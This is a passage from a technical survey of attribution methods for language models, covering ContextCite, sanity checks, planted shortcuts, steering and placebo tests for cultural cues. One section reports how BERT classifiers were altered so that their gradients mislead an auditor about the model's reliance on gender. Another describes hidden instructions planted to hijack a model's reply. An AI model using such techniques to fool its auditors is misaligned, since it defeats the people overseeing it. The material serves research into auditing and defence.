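Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by removing many pieces of text at once. Each run drops, on average, half of the sentences at random and records the probability of the original reply. After 32 to 256 runs, the method fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logit scale, from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fit is biased towards weights of zero, which lets 32 runs cover a context of 98 sentences.

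Random removal also handles redundant cues better than removing one cue at a time. In $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where either cue is enough, the output averages 1 when the first cue is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so a linear fit gives each cue 0.5. In $x_1 x_2$, where both cues are needed, the averages are 0.5 and 0, so each cue again gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, and neither method distinguishes the two cases.

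With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat gradient norms, average attention and one-at-a-time removal on question answering and summarisation. The evaluation removed sentences and measured how far the reply's log-probability fell, which suited ContextCite because it is itself fitted to removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the cause of the reply was known. They hid instructions in the context that hijacked the model's reply, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

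AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that learns how much each head should count, moves nearly all of the cost to a training stage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score each source $s$ by the sum

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

over layers $\ell$ and heads $h$, where $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a head's learned coefficient. Training took 32 removals on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new reply took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass. AT2 consistently outperformed the gradient norm, and coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

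Training takes less compute overall than running 32 removals for every new reply once there are more than about 2,000 replies. But the coefficients are specific to one model, so a study of ten models would need ten training runs, while gradient × input needs none.

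## Sanity checks, manipulation and impossibility theorems

A deletion test damages the prompt, and the damage itself may change the output. Other researchers have tested attribution methods by scrambling the model's weights, planting words they knew would decide the answer, or building models with misleading gradients. Some have proved limits on what can be learned from certain scores. Most of this work concerns image models or older text classifiers, so applying it to a language model's prompt takes some care.

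### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. If a map explains the trained model, it should look very different once the weights are random. In a second check, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

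The gradient changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps when the weights changed. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Such maps can look convincing because the outlines often coincide with the object the classifier recognised.

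For integrated gradients (IG) and gradient × input, the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the maps of absolute values stayed similar. In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this similarity largely to black pixels, which score exactly zero in any network when the baseline is black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, and two unsigned maps that share so many zeros have a rank correlation close to 1. Without those pixels the correlation was about 0.4, which is also what they got by multiplying one picture by two sets of random numbers and comparing the results. The remaining similarity therefore came from the picture, which IG multiplies by the averaged gradient.

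For text, the multiplication seems to do less harm. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the check on a BERT classifier of film reviews. The median cosine similarity between the IG scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. They explain that a token's score is a sum over many embedding dimensions, in which positive and negative products cancel, so little of the embedding's own pattern remains. Their sample was small, and the explanation applies only to signed sums. Nothing cancels when the products are pooled with an L2 norm, as Sarti and colleagues did, so a token with a large embedding might keep a high score even in a randomised model.

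*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) criticises the check itself. Many test pictures contain one centred object, and an untrained network may respond mostly to that object too, so similar maps before and after training are weak evidence against a method. Yona and Greenfeld built a task in which each image joined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one.

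Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified the opposite problem, that a useless method can pass. A map of pure noise gets an excellent result because it differs every time. They also showed that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's signal intact. The lower layers still ignore the same parts of the picture, and in some networks skip connections carry information around the scrambled layers. Language models also have skip connections, so even a faithful attribution may change only partly when the top layers are scrambled. When Binder and colleagues hid parts of pictures and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient, gradient × input and IG, the reverse of the order in the randomisation check.

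The result can also depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image transformer, IG maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.63 but a rank correlation of only 0.09. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one method for image models produced pixel rankings that barely changed after three layers were randomised (correlation about 1.00), while a measure of visual structure fell to around 0.5. Both papers use the check as one diagnostic among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass the check and still be uninformative.

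*Contrast-CAT* (2025) describes a related check for transformer text classifiers that compares the token rankings for two different classes without changing the model's parameters. Raw attention weights gave almost the same ranking for both, with correlations near 1, so they could hardly explain why the model chose one class over the other. An analyst could likewise compare a language model's token rankings for "green" and "orange". Some similarity would be legitimate, because "pumpkin" and "color" matter to both answers.

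### Planted shortcuts

A method's scores can depend on the model's weights and still pick out the wrong token. To test which methods find the right one, Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers whose decisive tokens they knew. They took short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments labelled as toxic or not, and added examples in which invented tokens determined the label. The resulting classifiers got at least 99.7% of new examples of this kind right, while classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, so the invented tokens must have decided the answers.

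The planted rules came in three forms. In the simplest, one token indicated the label. In another, that token indicated the label only if a second special token was also present, as with "Japan" and "here" in the earlier pumpkin example. In the last, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranked in its top one or two, depending on the rule. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and rule. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

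| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| IG, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Success on a simple rule also didn't carry over to harder ones. For the LSTM on long reviews, gradient × input found a single planted token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the rule also required a second token.

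Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its norm lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For the ordered pair in short reviews, IG scored 0.71 with a mask baseline and 0.14 with a padding baseline. Raising the number of IG steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most cases.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT, but this advice does not transfer well to cultural cues. Analysts who study "Japan" have already chosen their token and want to know which way it pushes the answer. A norm cannot show that direction. The planted shortcut tokens were also unusually strong because they determined the label every time, whereas a name or a dish may shift an answer only slightly. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on language models, half of the gradient results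 were worse than choosing tokens at random.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by hiding instructions in prompts, though they tested it with a method based on removing text. For cultural cues, one could fine-tune a model to answer "green" only when the prompt names Japan, then check whether "Japan" gets a large positive score.

### Gradients that mislead

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, considered a developer who wants to hide a model's reasoning from an outside auditor, a case that tests with planted shortcuts don't cover. They altered BERT classifiers so that the gradients pointed to irrelevant words, while the predictions stayed the same for 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs in a language inference task.

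One version was meant to make the first word of a text look most important. The table shows how often the first word of a film review received the highest score. "Gradient" here means the absolute value of gradient × input.

| Method | Original model | Altered model | Stronger alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| IG | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

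In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish surgeons from physicians by their biographies. They had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the model to rely on gender. Before they altered the trained model, gender pronouns had gradient scores 15% above the average token's. Afterwards the pronouns' scores were 56% below average, so an auditor might have concluded that gender hardly mattered. Their IG scores were still above average.

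This is possible because a function's outputs at some points barely constrain its slopes there. If a developer adds $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function $f(x)$, the output changes by at most 0.001, but the slope can change by as much as 10. With text, the slopes are even less constrained, because real prompts occupy only isolated points in the space of embeddings. Two models could give identical outputs for every possible prompt and still have different gradients at all of them. Ordinary training corrects the outputs at such points and constrains the slopes only indirectly, so gradients may also be erratic in models that nobody has manipulated.

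A small ripple of this kind has little effect on IG because IG averages slopes over a distance. With a single input, completeness limits the ripple's effect on the attribution to the amount by which it changes the output difference between the baseline and the input, which is at most 0.002 here. With many tokens, this limit applies only to the total, and errors for individual tokens could cancel out. The path also passes through blends that no prompt produces, where a model could behave differently without any user noticing. The stronger alteration in the table partly distorted IG's attributions too.

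Fine-tuning might remove a manipulation, but it would also change the model, so the auditor could not tell which change had altered the scores. A more direct safeguard is to replace "she" with "he" in the biography and see whether the prediction changes. The manipulation left predictions almost unchanged, so it could have little effect on this test. The experiments used BERT and LSTM classifiers, but the mathematical argument also applies to large language models. How much such manipulation matters in practice depends on whether the developer has a reason to mislead.

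### The impossibility theorem

IG's resistance might seem to recommend completeness as a safeguard, but completeness also limits what the scores can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered an analyst who sees only the attribution scores and wants to know how the model behaves near an input. For example, does the output rise or fall when a feature increases a little? The theorem has three main conditions:

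- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP meet both conditions.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units can represent such functions if they are large enough.

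A case with one feature illustrates the proof. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the question concerns values between 0.9 and 1.1. In this range, one model follows $x - 1$ and another follows $1 - x$, so both give 0 at the input. Below 0.9, each model follows a straight line to −0.5 at the baseline. By completeness, the feature's score is $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$ in both models, although the first rises near the input and the second falls. A third model could stay flat between 0.9 and 1.1 and get the same score.

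Changing the value at the baseline can give any of these models any score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because it lets each feature have its own function of this kind.

Here, "no better than random guessing" describes any rule that turns scores into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". The rule's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model, plus its worst-case chance of being right about a falling one, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The result covers worst cases over the whole set of models, so it doesn't imply that IG is wrong half the time on a particular trained network. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which gives the correct verdict if the neighbourhood is small enough. Gradient × input falls outside the theorem too, because it is not complete in general, but like any local method it can be wrong about larger changes.

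To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five datasets of numerical or categorical features and three of images. They tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the non-image data, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used text, so they provide only indirect evidence about language models.

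Their remedy is to define the question first and then run the model on inputs that answer it. They prove that this works for detecting whether a feature matters, provided the limit on how fast the output can change is known. If the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, their formula gives five random queries a 92% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output when one feature moves by up to 0.05. Broader questions need many more queries, and they estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features at once.

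### Comparing two given prompts

Most questions about cultural cues are narrow. An analyst can compare the pumpkin question about Japan with the same question about France by running the model on both and subtracting one logit difference from the other. IG would give "Japan" the same number if the French version were its baseline. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the proof relies on changing the model's output at the baseline, and here that output is part of what the analyst wants to know.

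The difficulty arises again if the analyst computes IG against a filler token and then draws conclusions about France. In the earlier invented example, "Japan" scored 3 against the filler, while the change was 5 against "France" and 0.5 against "Korea". The score would still have been 3 if the 5 and the 0.5 had been swapped. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem only for continuous inputs, but they expect the same argument to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

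Another problem arises when prompts differ in several places, as when one begins "I live in Osaka, Japan" and the other "I live in Lyon, France". Running the model on both gives the total effect, and IG divides it between the city and the country. But the division doesn't show what would happen if only the city changed. Two more runs, with "Lyon, Japan" and "Osaka, France", would show this, although both phrases are odd enough that the mismatch itself would affect the model.

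*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests a way to avoid the division. It proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can. In this example, "Osaka, Japan" would get a single score.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they had encountered this problem in their daily work. The paper suggests developing better evaluation measures so that practitioners can tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

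A method's settings also affect its results. Nguyen's tests showed that the ranking can change considerably when the target is a token's log-probability instead of its logit. A low correlation between two sets of scores may therefore result from different targets or baselines as much as from different methods.

Token rankings can also vary between near-copies of a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a test on ten copies of DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, each with slightly different random changes to its attention weights. Rankings of tokens by attention had an average correlation of 0.637 across the copies, and 88% of neighbouring token pairs switched order more than 10% of the time. Among fine-tuned copies, whose weights had changed far less, 14.5% of pairs did so. The 88% figure probably overstates the instability between ordinary versions of a model, and neither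 figure comes from gradient scores.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things, as a gradient norm and a signed score do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But that training changes the model, and methods can agree on a wrong answer. In the altered film-review classifier, the gradient and SmoothGrad both picked the irrelevant first word almost every time.

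Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining techniques that are as varied as possible. For a cultural cue, agreement between gradient × input and SmoothGrad adds little evidence, because both rely on gradients near the same prompt. Agreement between gradient × input and the effect of replacing "Japan" with "France" is much stronger evidence, because the replacement uses no gradients.

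## Attributions tested by use: in-context examples, steering and self-explanations

Another way to judge attribution scores is to use them. Accurate scores should help an analyst find the example that taught a model its task, change the model's behaviour, or check its explanation of an answer. These tests have measurable results, but a method can pass them for reasons other than accuracy.

### Finding the decisive example

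In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. After "France → Paris" and "Italy → Rome", it will probably continue "Japan →" with "Tokyo". *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that IG scores reliably captured how much individual examples influenced a prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, which matched results from methods that don't use gradients.

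That match is limited evidence, because attribution methods can have position biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found fairly consistent biases towards certain sentence positions in BERT-type classifiers, with IG among the most biased methods on BERT. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found a different pattern with gradient norms, which were highest for the first and last examples in the prompt. Its prompts mixed ten relevant examples with forty distractors and shuffled their order 30 times. The shuffling makes the examples' content an unlikely cause, but either the model or the method could produce the pattern.

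A better test needs a prompt in which one known example determines the correct answer. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which most examples fit two rules. In one, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters". Another example, "vvv → vvvvv", fits only the first rule, so the model should complete "i →" with "iii" rather than "ii". The paper includes five tasks of this kind and a simpler one that only requires recalling a listed pair.

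They fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to solve the tasks, and scored each example by summing its tokens' scores. A method succeeded if it ranked the decisive example first. On a looser measure, second place also counted, because the model needs a second example to compare with the decisive one. The gradient norm usually did best among the gradient methods, and IG did worst in all six tasks. No method worked well on three tasks, which depended on verbs, articles, adjectives or capital letters.

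Ye and colleagues suggest that IG did badly because the blended prompts along its path no longer pose the same task. The choice of target score may also have put IG at a disadvantage. For the gradient norm and gradient × input, they explained the probability of the right answer minus that of the answer under the other rule. For IG, they explained only the probability of the right answer, so examples could receive attribution for showing the format as well as for settling which rule applied.

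Removing examples one at a time worked best overall, but with the smallest Gemma 2 model it ranked the decisive example first in only 56% of cases on one task. Without that example, the model nearly always applied the same one of the two rules, getting 98% of questions right when that rule was correct and 0.5% when the other was. When that rule was correct, the model hardly depended on the decisive example, so a low score for the example may well be faithful, but the test counts it as an error. Similarly, "in America" may get a low score if the model defaults to an American setting anyway, even if a person would consider the phrase decisive.

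The premise of the test still seems reasonable for most prompts. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) examined models' internal activations and found that each example adds a small signal about the task, and that examples that make the task clear get more weight. Datta and colleagues may be right that IG tracks the influence of examples in general, but Ye and colleagues' results give little reason to prefer it to a gradient norm for finding the decisive example.

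### Irrelevant text in long prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence containing a password in a long, unrelated text and asked Llama 2 for the password. They measured the share of attribution that went to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half went to the unrelated text, and in prompts of 10,000 tokens that share could exceed 90%. The attribution methods they tested included the gradient norm, gradient × input and AT2, but not IG.

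This is a problem for claims that "Japan" received, say, 30% of the attribution, but it matters less for rankings. If 100 relevant tokens score 10 each and 4,000 irrelevant ones score 1 each, the relevant tokens get only 20% of the total, even though they all rank above the irrelevant ones.

### Steering with GrAInS

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the lists of numbers it computes in each layer. *GrAInS* uses attribution to build that vector:

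1. Collect 50 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, such as a true and a false answer to the same question.
2. Use the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one as the target score, and compute a signed IG score for each token.
3. Select the three tokens with the highest positive scores and the three with the most negative scores.
4. Replace the positive tokens with the baseline and run the model again. In each layer, subtract the new activation at the last position from the original one. Do the same for the negative tokens.
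5. In each layer, find the main direction of the positive differences across the 50 prompts (their first principal component), $v^+$, and the main direction of the negative ones, $v^-$. The steering vector is $v = v^+ - v^-$.
6. While the model generates text, add the vector to the activation $h$ at every layer and position, and rescale the result to its original length:

$$\tilde{h} = (h + \lambda v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \lambda v \rVert}$$

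The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. A principal component has no natural sign, so the software also has to set one for each direction. The first five steps run only once and took about 96 seconds for one dataset. Adding the vector slows generation by less than 4%.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Toxigen concerns toxic language, and FaithEval tests whether a model sticks to the text it was given. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. CAA, another steering method, compares activations for good and bad answers without scoring any tokens.

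| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama | Toxigen, Llama | FaithEval, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen | Toxigen, Qwen | FaithEval, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 51.2 | 68.0 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| LoRA | 40.7 | 58.8 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| CAA | 44.6 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| GrAInS | 47.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 59.9 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

GrAInS did best in five of the six columns. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 69.3 to 69.2, while CAA lowered it to 51.5. In a version for models that also process pictures, GrAInS selected 20 tokens of each sign from the text and picture together, and the rate of invented details in LLaVA's answers fell from 0.62 to 0.51.

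The developers tested how much the choice of tokens mattered by changing only the selection method. The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the three text datasets.

| Tokens selected by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.1 |
| Random choice | 52.8 |
| Plain gradient | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2 |
| IG | 59.8 |

Random tokens produced more than a quarter of IG's gain, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on attribution. SmoothGrad was slightly better than IG on FaithEval. The IG scores used only five steps, so they may not have added up to the right total. Steering seems to depend more on choosing roughly the right tokens than on having accurate scores.

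### Useful or faithful?

The best evidence that GrAInS uses faithful scores is a separate deletion test, in which removing the most negative tokens raised the models' preference for the good answer and removing the most positive ones lowered it. Steering tests the scores less directly, because the vector is computed from 50 earlier prompts and then applied to new ones whose tokens have no scores. An unfaithful method could still steer well if it happened to select tokens, such as the subject of each question, whose removal shifts the activations in a useful direction.

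Beating random selection does not settle the matter either, as Wang and Veitch (2025) found for parts of a model in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated an earlier experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. With the original edits, these heads worked much better than random ones.

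Wang and Veitch then used a fine-tuning technique to search for the best edit to any given set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, which did about as well as training with no restriction on which heads to change. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were just as effective alone, and none of these was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The chosen heads had seemed better than others because the original edits suited them.

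IG's lead over random tokens could have a similar cause, since GrAInS compared the selection methods using only one way of turning tokens into a vector. An earlier study of where models store facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), also found that the evidence for a location was unrelated to how well edits worked there. These findings make successful steering weak evidence that IG picks the right words in a prompt, though they don't show that it picks the wrong ones, because both studies concern locations inside a model. Even if an analyst successfully used the recipe to make a model favour locally appropriate answers, that would not establish that "Japan" had caused its earlier answer, "green".

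### Asking the model

Instead of computing scores, a user could ask the model which words influenced its answer. Ye and colleagues tested a similar approach by asking models to name the most informative example in the prompt. Larger models tended to do better, especially on the recall task, while gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. When the prompt contained more examples, the models' answers became less accurate, but gradient methods held steady or improved.

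Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared attributions for an answer with attributions for the model's explanation of it. The model first answers a multiple-choice question and then explains its choice. One set of scores explains the log-probability of the answer, and the other the log-probability of the whole explanation. If both depend on the same words in the question, the two rankings should be similar. The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

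$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks, and $m$ is the number of tokens. An invented example has four tokens:

| Token | Rank for the answer | Rank for explanation A | Rank for explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| pumpkin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| color | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| please | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Explanation A has a correlation of 0.8 with the answer. Explanation B, which depends least on "Japan", has a correlation of −0.2.

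Admoni and colleagues collected over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They computed scores with LIME and a version of IG from Captum. The average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME and between 0.39 and 0.46 with IG. The LIME correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers. Correlations varied widely among explanations of the same answer. On commonsense questions, the larger model's worst of five explanations had an average LIME correlation of 0.05, and its best had an average of 0.32.

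The higher figures for IG are hard to interpret. Both sets of scores cover the same question, so a token's position or embedding could raise or lower both of its scores, whatever the answer. Comparing the answer's scores with those for an explanation of a different answer would show how much of the correlation comes from such effects. Cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest scores, was only about 0.02 for IG. This suggests that the most important tokens often differed even when the overall rankings were somewhat alike. Those tokens are the ones of interest when measuring a cultural cue.

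### Training for agreement

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to give explanations that agreed better with their answers. Out of five explanations for each question, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the one with the highest correlation more likely relative to the one with the lowest. The table gives the average correlation for the larger Llama model on commonsense questions.

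| Who answers and who explains | LIME | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Original model does both | 0.182 | 0.425 |
| Original model answers, trained model explains | 0.202 | 0.427 |
| Trained model does both | 0.206 | 0.437 |

The gains were small, and accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the best explanations lowered the LIME figure to 0.107 when the trained model did both. On a Qwen model, DPO raised the correlation of the worst explanations only from 0.108 to 0.109, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

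Improvement on one attribution method also did not carry over to another. After training with IG scores, the larger Llama model's correlation as measured by LIME stayed at 0.177. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different kinds of importance. LIME and IG chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, which is how often two random choices would match. Admoni and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement, but it suggests that at least one method's ranking of explanations may be mostly noise.

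They trained only on rank correlation, but cosine similarity improved too, so they argue that the training did not merely exploit quirks of one method. This is weak evidence, because both measures use the same attribution scores and would share their errors.

Even perfect agreement between the attributions for an answer and its explanation means only that the same words influenced both texts. The explanation can still be wrong about what those words did. Suppose a model answers "green" because of "Japan" and then writes "The country made no difference, since pumpkins are green everywhere." The word "Japan" may score highly for both texts, because the explanation's mention of "the country" depends on it.

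Low agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is false either. An explanation is usually much longer than the answer, and its phrasing can be attributed to many words in the question, so a model could correctly name "Japan" as the reason and still get a low correlation. Readers are unlikely to notice the difference between high and low agreement. Three annotators rated the explanations' plausibility at an average of 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after it.

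Training also changes which model gives the explanation. For a user who wants to understand the original model's answer, the relevant result is the table's middle row, where agreement rose by 0.020 with LIME and 0.002 with IG. A more direct test would be to ask the original model whether "Japan" affected its answer, then replace "Japan" with "France" in the question and see whether the answer changes.

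## Cultural cues measured from outputs alone

The most direct test of a cultural cue is to edit it and record how the answer changes. Researchers have done this with countries, names, religions and dialects, mostly without looking inside the models. These tests measure the effect of a real edit, which a gradient score estimates, so any disagreement between the measurement and the estimate needs an explanation.

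### The placebo study

Many early studies added a country or another personal detail to a prompt and treated any change in the answers as a response to that detail. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), which covered seven models and seven datasets, found that such details could improve performance, but that the effect depended strongly on the model family and the wording of the prompt. The models may have been reacting to the presence of extra words, regardless of their meaning.

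In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with an idea from drug trials. They wrote prompts with nine kinds of personal detail. Four signal a culture: a country of residence, a name, a favourite food and a word for a relative. The other five served as placebos, which have a similar form to the cultural cues but should have no bearing on culture: a disease, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number. A house number fits this definition well, but diseases and hobbies have some connection to regions.

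The study combined 30 cues of each kind, five wordings and 50 questions from each of four datasets into 270,000 prompts per model. Answers should depend on culture in EtiCor, which covers regional etiquette, and CALI, which tests inferences that can differ between India and the United States, but not in science questions from MMLU or everyday moral judgements from ETHICS.

If a model handles the cues sensibly, its answers should vary most when a cultural cue accompanies a cultural question, and little otherwise. Mukherjee and colleagues counted how often each cue led to each answer across the five wordings, then took the variance of these counts over the 30 cues. If half the cues produce "acceptable" all five times and the other half never do, the variance for that answer is 6.25. If all cues produce it equally often, the variance is zero.

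Only GPT-4 came close to the expected pattern. Answers from Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues, on both kinds of dataset. Adding a country or a food changed up to 15 of Llama's 50 science answers. Mentioning India changed 7 of them and mentioning biryani changed 14, although both cues suggest the same country. Mentioning a disease changed Llama's science answers the most.

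Some replies show how a placebo can take an answer off topic. One ETHICS item describes a person who picked a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt mentioned a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama assessed the sentence's grammar and called it acceptable. Llama treated the item as a moral question when Java replaced Groovy, and called it unacceptable.

GPT-4's answers also varied on ETHICS, but the items where they varied were often real dilemmas that cultures might resolve differently. In the published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore limit their doubts to models that are unstable when arbitrary cues are added. All four models are now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

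The placebo control is still useful, as three imaginary models answering the pumpkin question show:

| Added detail | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | orange | orange | orange |
| "I live in Japan" | green | orange | green |
| "I live in France" | orange | orange | green |
| "My house number is 8" | orange | orange | green |

From the first two rows alone, A and C would both seem to associate Japanese pumpkins with the color green. The row with the house number shows that C switches to "green" whenever the prompt contains an extra sentence.

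With real models the contrast is rarely so clear, and the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also used placebo details, in tasks where models rated texts. Some placebo shifts were larger than the shifts from demographic details, but the demographic shifts were more systematic. A count of changed answers would miss that difference, so it is better to record the direction of each change and repeat the test on many questions.

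### Matching the size of the edit

A house number is a suitable control for an added sentence, but a paraphrase is a better control when an experiment changes words throughout a text, such as "he" to "she". In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%.

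The control paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one question about patient care, Llama 3.1 changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the amount of text changed when they re-examined MedPerturb, an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests. All five involved the smaller of two Llama models and a "colorful" style, with exclamations and words like "really", and none involved gender.

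Running the same prompt repeatedly is a weaker control because it measures only the randomness of sampling. Against this control, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

A null result here does not prove that gender has no effect, because the sample was small and a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning of a medical text, which makes the comparison stricter. But the procedure can detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

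Comparing outputs can detect even a weak cue if the measure is fine enough. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen 3 models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They measured the logit of "professor" minus that of "nurse". Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered this difference by about 0.5, which cuts the odds of "professor" over "nurse" by roughly 40%. On the larger model, however, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher after the swap than after a paraphrase. For most biographies, the two logits differed by far more than 0.5, so the shift rarely changed the answer.

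This experiment could also test gradient × input. An analyst could use the same logit difference as the target score and see whether the attributions for the gendered words have the right sign and roughly the right total.

The consistency of an effect matters as much as its size. On DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, the raw effects reached one unit of log-odds, twice the effect in the biographies. But over the 70 scenarios, none of the 14 contrasts had an effect distinguishable from the effect of a matched paraphrase.

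### Different cues for the same group

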